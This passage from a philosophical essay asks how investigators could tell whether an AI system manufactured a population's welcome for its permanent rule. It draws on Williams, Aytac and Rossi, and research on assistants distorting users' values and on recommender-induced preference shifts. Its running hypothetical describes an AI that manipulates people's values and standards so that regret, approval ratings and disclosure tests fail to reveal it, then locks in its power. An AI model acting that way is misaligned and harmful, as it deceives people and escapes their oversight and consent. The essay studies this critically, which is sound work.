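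Transcripts rarely reveal someone's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. A language model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then graded the potential in the rest from none to severe and, where it was at least moderate, looked for signs that distortion had occurred. On a test set, over 95% of the model's grades were within one level of human grades.

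Severe potential was rare. The most common type, potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. Signs that beliefs had been distorted appeared in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720), and signs that actions had been distorted appeared in 0.018% (roughly 270). The researchers found no such signs for value judgements.

This was despite ample opportunity, since the researchers' closer look at value judgements drew on 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential. In nearly all of them, users asked for moral verdicts, often on a partner or on their own behaviour, and they seldom pushed back against the answer. The difference probably comes from the signs available in each case. An observer can tell that a belief is false without the user's agreement. Some users confronted people they wrongly thought were conspiring against them, and most of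 those with distorted beliefs showed no regret and went on believing. For actions, the researchers could look for users who sent a message the assistant had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". Value judgements give an observer no independent fact to check, so the main sign was regret or resentment that the user expressed in the same conversation.

Sharma and colleagues say that finding no such cases is not evidence that there were none, because people can lose themselves in a relationship for years before they realise it. They think their estimates are probably a lower bound.

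### Why successful shaping leaves no regret

A person can regret a change in her values only if she has a standard by which the change looks bad. If an influence changes her values but leaves that standard in place, she may regret the change once she notices it. If it changes the standard too, she has no basis for regret. So the more completely an influence succeeds, the less likely regret is to reveal it.

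Suppose an assistant distorts the value judgements of 1,000 users. Of these, 200 keep the standards that would lead them to object, half of those 200 notice the distortion, and one in ten of those who notice says so in the same conversation. An investigator searching for regret finds 10 cases. After an update, the assistant changes users' standards more thoroughly, and only 20 users keep theirs. If the same proportions notice and speak up, the investigator now finds one case. The count has fallen by 90% while the number of people affected has stayed the same, and a company that tracked only regret would conclude that the update had made its assistant safer.

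People can also feel regret when nothing has distorted their values. A man might leave an unhappy marriage after months of thought and bitterly regret it on his first evening alone. Someone who writes "it wasn't me" about an unkind message may be making an excuse. So an investigator who finds regret still has to ask what the person regrets and by what standard.

Even so, regret is far more informative than its absence. Rosa recoiled from her own support for the arrangement, and when she says that support was never hers, she gives an investigator good reason to examine how she came to have it. Asking people again months later, away from the influence, could also reveal regret that a single conversation misses, at least if some of their earlier standards survive or recover. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so their method could not detect this later regret. Waiting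 would not help with the Shaped population either if the system never stopped influencing it.

### Approval ratings

Even if people seldom complain about influence on their values, they may still like it less. Sharma and colleagues examined this possibility using a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than rated conversations did overall, whether the potential distortion was of beliefs, value judgements or actions. Approval was also above the overall rate when there were signs that beliefs had actually been distorted, but well below it when there were signs that value judgements or actions had been.

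Unlike the December sample, the rated sample therefore included some conversations in which distorted value judgements seemed to have taken effect. The two results don't conflict, because people choose which conversations to rate, and Sharma and colleagues warn that problematic ones may be over-represented. The low approval in these cases is also less reassuring than it seems, because the researchers often identified them by the user's regret, and a user who has just written that she regrets taking the advice is unlikely to click thumbs up. People whose values changed without any regret would not be in that group.

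Other limits apply to the whole comparison. Each rating covers an entire conversation, so a user may have liked one part and disliked another. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different response, such as one that asked them what they thought was right. The high ratings might also reflect a settled human wish to defer to someone else, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, and a person can autonomously decide to take advice.

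The ratings do establish that approval is poor evidence that an assistant has left someone's values alone. This matters because AI companies use people's preferences in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible responses so that training can favour the better ones. They used 360 prompts designed to elicit responses that take over a user's judgement. Picking the model's highest-scoring response did not much change how often such responses appeared, so the scores gave little protection against them.

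### What a passed disclosure test is worth

Disclosure seems to avoid some of these problems, because the investigator tells people how they acquired a value instead of waiting for them to notice. But how much we can learn from their response depends on whether the influence also shaped the standards they judge by.

Suppose many populations welcome a permanent arrangement. Half came to welcome it openly, and in the other half someone manufactured the welcome. An investigator examines one population without knowing which kind it is. She tells its people the true history of their endorsement, and the population passes if most of them still stand by it. Open populations pass only 60% of the time, because even a fair public debate has episodes that people would be embarrassed to learn about.

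Let M mean that someone manufactured the welcome, and O that the population reached it openly. Because the two are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives

P(M | pass) = P(pass | M) / [P(pass | M) + P(pass | O)].

If whoever manufactured a welcome left people's standards alone, most of those people will recoil when they learn it was manufactured. If such populations pass the test 10% of the time, populations that reached their view openly pass 60% of the time, and the investigator starts with a 50% probability of manufacture, a pass lowers that probability to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or about 14%. A pass is therefore strong evidence that the population reached its view openly.

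If the training shaped people's standards too, they will tend to approve of the training. If these populations pass 90% of the time, the probability of manufacture after a pass is now 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, so the same result is now weak evidence of manufacture.

| What the training shaped | Manufactured populations that pass | Probability of manufacture after a pass | Probability of manufacture after a fail |
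|---|---|---|---|
| Only the endorsement | 10% | 14% | 69% |
| The endorsement and the standards | 90% | 60% | 20% |

The last column is perhaps the stranger one. When training has shaped people's standards, a population appalled by its own history is probably open, because thorough training would have prevented that reaction.

In practice the investigator won't know which row applies. If q is the probability that a manufacturer would also have shaped people's standards, manufactured populations pass at a rate of 0.1(1 − q) + 0.9q. This equals the open populations' 60% when q is 0.625, and her estimate then stays at 50% whatever the result. A pass should reassure her if she thinks such thorough shaping is less likely than that, and worry her slightly if she thinks it is more likely.

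Interviewing more people would show more precisely whether the population passes, but not what a pass means, because everyone in a Shaped population may answer by standards from the same source. The rates in the example are invented, and measuring real ones would probably require many populations whose histories were already known. It would help to have evidence about the standards that doesn't rely on asking people whether they approve of them.

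### Comparing people with a baseline

One way to get such evidence is to compare people the influence reached with people it didn't. The second group provides a baseline for how values would have changed without the influence. The effect of the influence is the difference between what people value under it and what they would have valued without it.

Comparing people only before and after can make changes that would have happened anyway look like an effect of the false answers. In the study by Rieznik and colleagues, 5% of participants changed their voting intention after receiving false answers, but 3.9% of the group with unaltered answers also did, so about that many would probably have changed without the false answers. In the Swedish election experiment, by contrast, voters who received their own answers hardly moved, so nearly all of the 15.9-millimetre shift can be attributed to the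 false ones.

A baseline can also reveal influence when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose support for the arrangement stays at 90% for ten years in a district where the system selects what people read, but falls from 90% to 60% in a similar district without the system. The system has then kept support 30 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) develops this kind of comparison for AI systems. A recommender system designed to keep users engaged over a long period can do so by giving them tastes that are easier to satisfy. To detect this before release, designers first use records of past behaviour to train a model of how users' preferences change in response to what they see. They then use the model to estimate how preferences would shift under a proposed recommender,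 and compare the result with shifts they regard as safe, such as those that would occur without the system's interference. They can penalise a recommender for straying too far from the safe shifts. In simulations, recommenders with this penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged, but these results don't show how well the method would predict changes in real people.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Carroll and colleagues, models AI systems whose actions change the preferences by which people later judge those actions. A system that treats preferences as fixed may then get credit for changing them in ways that people wouldn't want. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of serving someone whose preferences change, and each either allowed undesirable influence or made the system too cautious to be of much use. In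 *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues also find it unclear what serving a person's preferences means once those preferences change. They propose that a system should instead meet the standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) develop parts of this approach in *Constructive Alignment*, arguing that researchers should measure and govern how AI systems affect people's preferences over time. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of someone's identity, and abstract values. This distinction matters for any baseline because two groups could want the same films but disagree about what makes a life go well. They also stress that values shift with age and between generations, which is another reason not to treat a person's earlier values as the baseline. They note that asking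 about a preference can help create it, so the comparison group has to answer the same questions as everyone else.

Kanwal and Tran want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, reflectively endorsed, well informed, protected from manipulation and empowering. A thoroughly trained Lena is coherent and endorses her values on reflection, so those two requirements do little to exclude her. Excluding her depends mostly on the requirement about manipulation, which needs one of the historical tests to define it.

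*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems rather than the people who use them. In one part of the test, a simulated user has a very unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and must choose between that value and a conventional benefit such as money. An assistant scores well if it helps the user pursue the unusual value and badly if it steers her towards the conventional benefit. Of the assistants tested, Anthropic's supported human agency most overall but least in this part.

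Such a test can show that an assistant tends to steer people, but not that the steering influences anyone, since no real person takes part. It also treats any steering as a fault, though a friend who asked whether you really wanted to give up a year's salary for a palindrome would probably be doing you a favour. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage people from using the results as an objective measure of agency.

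### What to use as the baseline

An estimate of a system's influence depends on the comparison group, because "without the influence" can mean several things. Suppose 70% of a system's users support a proposal, compared with 50% of similar people who see the same articles in order of publication and 60% of similar people who read the local newspapers. The system's influence is 20 percentage points if the investigator chooses the first group and 10 if they choose the second. Both groups have also been influenced, because editors choose what goes into newspapers and publishers decide what to print and when.

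The investigator can still give a clear answer if she asks a more specific question. A regulator deciding whether to allow the system might want to know what would happen if people went back to the newspapers, so she should use the newspaper readers as the comparison group. But there is no baseline for what people would value if nothing had shaped them, just as there are no standards a child would have had without any upbringing.

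People in the comparison group may have friends who use the system and pick up its influence from them, which would make the system's effect look smaller than it is. Averages can also hide influence. If a system makes 10 people in every 100 more trusting of authority and another 10 less so, average trust may not change. Once a system reaches everyone, there may be no comparison group left.

A good comparison group, where one exists, can help with the puzzle about disclosure. The investigator could ask both groups to judge ways of forming opinions, such as parental teaching, paid advertising, and training by an institution that gains from being trusted. If people under the system are far more tolerant of the last of these than similar people elsewhere, the system has probably shifted the standards by which they would judge their own history. She should then give more weight to the second row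 of the table, and less to the fact that they pass.

### Why influence does not settle legitimacy

Even with a perfect baseline, an investigator could learn only how much difference the influence made. Suppose that in three similar towns, 40% of people support a new sewage works. The first town gets a good science teacher who explains how disease spreads and answers every objection, and support rises to 65%. In the second, an app rewards people for approving until approval becomes automatic, and support also rises to 65%. The third town gets neither, and support drifts up to 45%. Compared with the third town, the teacher and the app had the same effect, 20 percentage points.

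The size of the difference doesn't help either. A teacher who persuades everyone has more influence than an app that conditions one person in fifty, but that doesn't make the app preferable. To tell persuasion from conditioning, the investigator has to look at how the change came about, using something like Ammann's criterion of whether people directed the change and could have stopped it.

Treating natural change as safe, as Carroll and colleagues suggest a designer might, therefore requires a value judgement as well as a measurement. A town left to itself may come to despise a minority, and an influence that prevented this would count as a departure from the baseline. Designers might still penalise large departures as a precaution, because a system that can move people a long way in a bad direction is dangerous even if it sometimes moves them in a good one. But the penalty would be the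 same for a patient teacher and a conditioning app if they moved people equally far.

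## Applying the tests to a whole population and an irreversible choice

An investigator could compare the three towns because one of them had neither the teacher nor the app. When a system has shaped everyone, she has no unaffected group for comparison and no critic who grew up outside its influence, and the system may have trained her too.

### When nobody escaped the influence

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, suspect that AI systems are already making groups untouched by their influence harder to find. Language models learn from what people write and do, people increasingly take advice from the models, and later models learn from the people earlier ones advised. Researchers who worry about this often propose keeping data from before the models existed or filtering out machine-written text. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno reply that these measures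 can keep a dataset clean but can't make people's behaviour independent again. For example, an archive of opinions from 2015 can't show what people would think today if nobody had consulted a model since.

Their paper argues for a research programme and doesn't report new findings. They accept that nobody yet knows how often people let a model make a serious decision for them, and they stress that use of these systems varies with age, education, profession and culture. So some people are still hardly influenced by these systems, and the Shaped population is an extreme case.

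The lack of an outside critic matters because people inside a closed society may never think to question it. The philosopher Bernard Williams observes that criticism of an accepted order often starts with some influence from elsewhere. If one system covers the whole world, that influence can come only from past societies.

Adding more investigators doesn't help much if they all learned their standards from the system. Suppose ten investigators all clear the system. If each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly clearing a guilty system, the chance that all ten were wrong would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if the system taught all of them that training people to trust experts is simply good schooling, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the chance may be close to 20%.

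An investigator whose standards have been shaped can still establish that the system changed a woman's reading every time the woman had doubts, even if the investigator thinks this was kind. The investigator's standards do more damage if they affect what she bothers to look up.

### Records, latecomers and documents

Old surveys, letters and parliamentary debates can show how people judged things before the system reached them. The most useful ones are about methods of persuasion rather than the arrangement itself. If 80% of people once said that no government should train its citizens to approve of it, and only 20% say so now, the standard people would use to judge their own training has changed. This doesn't prove that the system changed it, since people also change their minds about methods for good reasons. The investigator also needs to know who kept the archive. If the system decides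 which letters turn up in a search, the record may be no more independent than an interview.

Systems seldom reach everyone on the same day, so people who got this one later can serve as a control group. Suppose the north of the country had it for five years before the south did, and in that time support for the arrangement rose from 45% to 75% in the north and from 45% to 50% in the south. This suggests an effect of about 25 percentage points. If support in the south then jumps once the system arrives there, the difference is harder to attribute to something peculiar to the north. People who merely use the system less are a weaker control group, because whatever kept them away may also explain their views. For example, a monastery that refused to install the system would probably have opposed permanent rule by a machine even if the system had no effect on its users' views.

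An investigator needs design papers, instructions and logs to find out how the system changed people's views. These could show what the makers rewarded the system for, whether it tracked people's doubts, and whether it would have stopped if those doubts had been sound. What the makers hid also matters. A memo warning that people would stop approving if they learned about the rewards is evidence that their approval depended on secrecy, which Colburn calls a covert explanation.

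Secrecy can have innocent reasons, though, such as keeping a design from competitors. And if a system learned by trial and error to raise approval, there may be no memo describing a plan, but its logs could still show what it did. Logs are the best of these substitutes because an investigator can use them without relying on anyone's present opinion of the training, although she still has to decide what they imply.

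### Acceptance that a power produced

Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, proposes a way of judging such evidence that he designed for whole societies. He starts from the claim that a state owes each person it rules some justification of its power, since being able to coerce people doesn't by itself make it right to do so. People's acceptance of this justification normally counts in the state's favour, but Williams holds that it doesn't count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. He calls this the critical theory principle, after the Frankfurt School's tradition of social criticism.

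Mele and Christman ask whether a value is a person's own, while Williams asks whether people's acceptance of the power over them helps justify it. His principle is that acceptance doesn't count if it was produced by the coercive power it is supposed to justify. The principle is easy to apply to a dictator whose police beat children until they praise him, because the praise gives him no claim to rule. It is much harder to apply to milder cases, and Williams says the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as having been "produced by" coercive power.

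The Shaped population also raises a difficulty about timing. Before the vote, the system had power over what people read, but it did not yet collect taxes or command an army. So, strictly, the power that produced the acceptance was not the coercive power that the acceptance was meant to justify. A broader version of the principle, in Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness*, avoids this problem. It applies when one party has more power than another, a story justifies the difference, and the stronger party's power is the basic cause of the weaker party's belief in the story. This version fits the system from the start. The narrower version also fits after the vote if the system continues to train the people it now coerces.

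Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, explains that a theory of legitimacy needs to require more than people's assent. Assent alone would make legitimacy trivial, because it may be "an artefact of power". On his reading, Williams adds the counterfactual condition that people would still have accepted their rulers' legitimacy if they had not been subject to force.

### Williams's four steps

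Williams accepts that having a cause doesn't by itself discredit a belief, since good teachers influence their pupils too. Showing that a belief benefits the powerful isn't enough to discredit it either. A critic who infers from the benefit that the powerful caused the belief is assuming what she needs to show.

In *Truth and Truthfulness*, he therefore turns the principle into a question about a group: if its members properly understood how they came to hold a belief, would they give it up? This closely resembles Christman's test and has the same weakness. If people reflect using all their present beliefs, Williams says, almost anything will pass. If they have to use an outsider's beliefs, the test only repeats the outsider's opinion. His solution is to begin with what people believe now and follow a line of criticism that they could work through themselves:

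1. The arrangement is basically just.
2. We believe this only because members of the more powerful party trained us to.
3. They are in a sound position to tell us so only if the arrangement really is just, because their authority comes from it.
4. There are good explanations of why they would teach this that don't imply it is true.

Lena thinks the system's permanent rule is just, and she learns that she thinks so because the system trained her. She trusted it as a teacher because she took it to be a wise and rightful ruler, which is what it was teaching her. She then reads that its makers rewarded it for raising approval, so it would have taught her the same thing even if its rule had been a disaster. The training now gives her no reason to believe that its rule is just.

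Mathematics survives the same scrutiny. No one has an obvious reason to teach that seven times eight is fifty-six unless it is true, and pupils learn in the same lessons how they could check it.

Williams thinks the result is more than doubt. The inequality of power remains, and without the story it looks like little more than control, so he concludes that the arrangement was unjust even while everyone accepted it. That last step seems too quick for Lena's case, because losing a bad reason to believe the arrangement is just doesn't show that there are no good ones.

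Still, the steps are better than telling Lena her history and waiting for her reaction, because they don't require her to dislike having been trained. She only has to see that a teacher who would say the same thing whether or not it was true gives her no evidence for it, and she may still be able to see that after being trained to trust experts.

Because of the word "only" in the second step, the argument goes no further if Lena can point to thirty years of falling disease and honest courts, which give her a way to assess the system without relying on its authority. If all her figures come from the system, the argument applies again. It also requires people to work through the steps themselves. Williams says that in a society like that of *Brave New World*, the rulers have dulled reflection so much that people may never wonder whether their arrangements are just. An investigator can still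 say what they ought to conclude, but she is then reflecting for them.

Starting from people's present beliefs need not favour the government they already have. Prinz and Rossi (2017), drawing partly on Williams, argue in *Political Realism as Ideology Critique* that political theorists can start from facts about existing politics and still envisage radical departures from it. Lena's case supports their argument, since she starts out loyal and loses her main reason for loyalty in four steps.

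### Beliefs people would give up if they knew why they held them

Raymond Geuss, who reconstructed the Frankfurt tradition in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), calls a belief reflectively unacceptable to people if they would give it up on learning how they came to hold it. A tenant might stop believing that his landlord's family deserves its land when he realises that his grandfather taught the belief to his children because tenants who doubted it lost their farms. The test applies the tenant's own standards for what is worth believing, so nobody can accuse the critic of imposing hers.

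This is also why Geuss's account has trouble with Lena, whose standards approve of the training. Williams's does somewhat better because he specifies which discovery ought to matter, namely that the teacher gains from the belief and nobody can check it independently. A person who discovers this might feel no urge to give up the belief and still have lost her reason for holding it.

Jürgen Habermas tries not to depend on people's present standards. On Geuss's paraphrase, which Williams quotes, a true statement is one that everybody would agree on if they could discuss all of human experience, without coercion, for as long as they liked. Williams objects that conversation always involves some power, including the power of a good argument, and that nobody can say in advance, as a general rule, which kinds are improper. It is also impossible to hold such a conversation in practice, so a shaped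 investigator would have to guess how it would end.

Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that Williams's principle is an epistemic criterion about which beliefs survive reflection. He thinks this fits poorly with Williams's aim of deriving political norms from practices inherent in political life. Someone who cares more about the principle than that aim could accept that the principle is epistemic.

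### A judge in its own case

*Ideology Critique without Morality* (Aytac and Rossi, 2022) develops the epistemic version. A journal editor would be reckless to let an author referee her own manuscript, even if she were its best critic. Aytac and Rossi think the same is true of a ruling group that teaches everyone else why it should rule.

Aytac and Rossi object that such teaching is circular, because people accept the group's authority because the group tells them to. It is also likely to be biased, since psychologists have found that people tend to believe information that suits their own group. Subordinate groups do this too, but only a powerful group can spread its bias through a whole society and shield it from challenge. Aytac and Rossi therefore reject a belief, concept or habit when hierarchical power explains why it is so widespread and its persistence helps preserve the order that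 relies on that power.

Aytac and Rossi's example is a patriarchal society in which nearly everyone thinks that "father has everyone's best interests at heart". If the belief persists because fathers instil it, people have no good basis for it, but they do not infer that the belief is false. One person may support absolute monarchy because she was indoctrinated as a child and another because *Leviathan* convinced her, and exposing the indoctrination does not weaken the second person's reasons.

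The Shaped population's welcome meets both conditions if the training explains most of the welcome and the system needed it to gain and keep power. The psychological part of the argument applies less well, because the research is about people who identify with a group. But a system rewarded for raising approval would choose arguments for their effect on approval rather than their truth, so its claims would be unreliable for a similar reason.

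Investigators using this approach do not have to settle whether Lena's standards are her own. They have to trace how a belief spread and whom it keeps in power, which requires no theory of autonomy and, Aytac and Rossi argue, no moral premises that the investigators' own society may have distorted. Aytac and Rossi admit that power also affects people's norms for forming beliefs, but think it distorts these norms less than moral ones, which bear more directly on obedience. That may be true of most societies, but it is less reassuring about a system that set out to train habits of judgement.

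Sleat (2025), in *Against realist ideology critique*, argues that the attempt to criticise ideology without relying on morality is misguided. Some moral premise does seem necessary to conclude that a belief shouldn't help to install a permanent government because it lacks justification. Aytac and Rossi could agree, since they claim only to evaluate beliefs and leave others to say what anyone should do.

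### Every lasting state teaches its citizens to support it

Children learn about their constitution in schools that it protects, and they sing the national anthem before they can judge its words. If acceptance never counts when a government helped to produce it, hardly any government passes, and the Shaped population's welcome failing the same test tells us very little.

Aytac and Rossi partly accept this. They say their test may well discredit beliefs that support many states, corporations and families, and they regard that as a strength. But it doesn't help to tell the two populations apart.

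Their other, more helpful reply is that a society needs some hierarchy to pass on its way of life, and they object only to any hierarchy beyond that. They don't claim to know exactly where the limit is, but comparing societies can give an idea. If one country raises cooperative citizens while letting pupils read the government's critics, another can't defend banning such reading as necessary for social order.

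Williams's contrast with mathematics suggests a further reply. A state that teaches children to read and count gives them means of checking what it tells them about itself, as long as they also have access to reading material and accurate figures. Williams treats freedom of speech as a basic right partly because, without true information and the chance to criticise, no one can find out what a government is doing.

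The Open population does well by this measure. Its schools no doubt taught some deference, but opponents of the arrangement published and organised for thirty years, and the system did not control the argument, so the population's acceptance did not come from the power it was accepting. But once the system governs the population, it will probably run the schools too, and the grandchildren's approval will then come partly from the system itself.

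### The children of sincere parents

Suppose now that the system stopped shaping anyone on the day it won the vote. A year later Lena has a daughter, Mara. Lena answers Mara's questions, lets her argue and gives her books by opponents of the arrangement. Lena believes everything she tells Mara. At thirty, Mara welcomes the arrangement as warmly as her mother does.

Mara passes the tests of her own history. Nobody bypassed her capacities, so she passes Mele's test. She took responsibility for her reasoning in the way most children do, as Fischer and Ravizza require. Nobody steered her back whenever she strayed, so there was no tracking in Yaffe's sense. On Haji and Cuypers's view, her upbringing was education and not indoctrination. If she learns how her mother raised her, she will probably be grateful, which would satisfy Christman's test.

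If the test counted her mother's history as part of Mara's own, Mara might fail it, because she might feel differently about her welcome once she learned that the values her mother passed on came from a training programme. But everyone would fail a test this strict, because everyone's values go back to ancestors whom somebody bullied, deceived or converted by force.

It seems better to say that Mara's welcome is her own but may do little to support the arrangement. If a clerk honestly copies a forged deed and other clerks copy his copy, none of them has done anything wrong, but even a hundred copies don't make the deed genuine. Similarly, if a million parents sincerely pass on a belief the system planted, their children's agreement doesn't provide a million new pieces of evidence that the system should rule.

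A test of the institution's history can detect this because it traces the acceptance back to what produced it, even when that lies outside Mara's home. Aytac and Rossi trace a similar route through families in their discussion of neopatriarchy, a term scholars use for some states in the Middle East and North Africa that have modernised while keeping patriarchal family laws. Families teach children to respect fathers and elders, and political leaders then present themselves as fathers of the nation. The leaders don't have to teach children this obedience themselves, because they can help preserve the kind of family that teaches it and then draw on it.

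Those states still support the families, but the system in Mara's case has withdrawn, so its influence should fade. Suppose half the children in each generation adopt their parents' view, while the other half examine the arrangement for themselves and 40% of them decide in its favour. If s is the share of parents who support the arrangement, the share of children who support it is 0.5s + 0.5 × 0.4. Without the training, support would have started at 40% and stayed there.

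| Generation | Support after the training | Support without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| Children | 65% | 40% | 25 points |
| Grandchildren | 52.5% | 40% | 12.5 points |
| Great-grandchildren | 46.25% | 40% | 6.25 points |

The difference halves each time, which suggests that a conquest nine hundred years ago needn't discredit a country's acceptance of its government today if people have had many chances to reconsider. But how fast the difference shrinks depends on how many people actually reconsider. If every child adopted her parents' view, support would stay at 90% forever, and the training would still explain 50 points of it.

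### What lock-in adds

In the example, a majority of the great-grandchildren reject the arrangement. If they had elections, they could vote it out, and the original manipulation would have been a long but temporary wrong. Under lock-in, they lack this usual means of recovering from their ancestors' mistake.

John Stuart Mill defended free discussion partly by arguing that people have often been certain and wrong. His argument also applies to a society's values. A population that is sincerely sure of its view, and reached it openly, may still learn something in fifty years that changes its mind, so lock-in is risky even for the Open population. It is riskier for the Shaped one, because the training gives people another reason to expect that their descendants will want to undo the choice.

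Lock-in also makes later evidence unreliable. If surveys a century later find everyone content with a system they can't replace, some people may be like Elster's fox, content only because they can't have anything else.

A population's choice can also bind people who never consented to it. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and used mortality tables to calculate that every constitution should expire after nineteen years. Madison replied that this would cause constant upheaval, and that people who leave an inherited law in place can reasonably be presumed to have agreed to it.

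Madison's reply is a good defence of an ordinary constitution, which later citizens can amend, but it fails for a locked-in arrangement. If Mara can't repeal the arrangement, the fact that she leaves it in place isn't evidence that she assents. Every generation binds the next in some ways, for instance by building cities in certain places, but usually leaves it able to choose its own rulers.

This objection applies equally to both populations. If an investigator showed that the Open population's welcome was entirely free of manipulation, she would have established only that the voters bound themselves autonomously. She would still need a separate argument for binding their great-grandchildren.

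### Who has to prove what

We ordinarily assume that adults' opinions are their own until someone shows otherwise. It would be intolerable if people had to document their childhoods before their votes counted. This presumption protects individuals, and we can keep it while applying a different rule to an institution that seeks permanent power based on their votes.

The rule differs partly because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose that delaying the arrangement for ten years would reduce a society's welfare by 1 unit, whether or not the welcome was manufactured, and that making it permanent on the basis of a manufactured welcome would reduce welfare by 50. If ten years of inquiry would reliably reveal manufacture, delay is worthwhile whenever the probability of manufacture is above 2% (1/50). If people could reverse the choice later, the mistake might reduce welfare by only 4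 units, and delay would be worthwhile only above 25%.

The figures are invented, and an urgent problem could change them. If the system would prevent a war next year, waiting could lose far more than 1 unit. The calculation also assumes that people learn something by waiting. If the system kept choosing what they read during the ten years, they might end up less able to judge than when they started, so a useful delay would have to include a break from its influence.

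Another reason is Williams's view that whoever claims authority over people owes them a justification, which means the system and its makers have to make the case. They also hold the design papers and logs. If they refuse to produce them, it seems unfair to let them benefit from the critics' lack of proof. The burden of proof matters especially when a disclosure test leaves the investigator undecided.

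A reasonable standard would require the system's makers to show how it influenced people, and to show that opponents had a real chance to be heard and that support holds up among people who were out of its reach for some time. Requiring proof that nobody influenced anyone would be too strict, because no population could meet that standard. Not every irreversible choice needs even the more reasonable standard. The eradication of smallpox was meant to be permanent, but few people would say that doctors should first have traced how people came to dislike the disease. The standard should be strictest when a choice can't be undone, puts people under someone's power, and benefits whoever shaped their opinion of it.

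### What a finding of manufacture would permit

Suppose 90 of every 100 people welcome the arrangement, and an investigator establishes that 60 of those 90 do so only because of the training. Those 60 shouldn't be counted as opponents, because nobody knows what each of them would have thought otherwise, and some might have welcomed the arrangement after an open debate. The finding removes a reason for making the arrangement permanent, but doesn't favor any particular alternative.

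It also doesn't show that the arrangement is bad. Aytac and Rossi say that exposing self-justifying power doesn't settle whether an order is legitimate, because there may be independent reasons to support it. If the system does govern better than any parliament, exposing its methods doesn't change that.

The 60 also still hold their views and live by them. A foreign power that abolished the arrangement by force would be ruling them on terms they reject. If it then re-educated them until they were grateful, their gratitude would not count under Williams's principle, because the new rulers' power would have produced it. Williams warns that when people don't see themselves as victims, intervention can be hard to distinguish from "ideological imperialism". He thinks the case for intervening is stronger where the coercion is gross, as with torture and disappearances, partly because the state is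 then close to being at war with its own people.

A power to declare that other people's opinions were manufactured would be dangerous, because officials could abuse it against dissenters, as they could Wolf's test.

Milder responses are easier to defend. The investigator can publish the logs, press for an end to the training and give the system's critics access to the people it kept from them. She can also oppose permanence without opposing the system. People who want it to govern them can appoint it for ten years at a time and keep the power to dismiss it. Those who want the arrangement to be permanent wouldn't get that, but they would still get the government they voted for, and Mara's generation could vote on it too.
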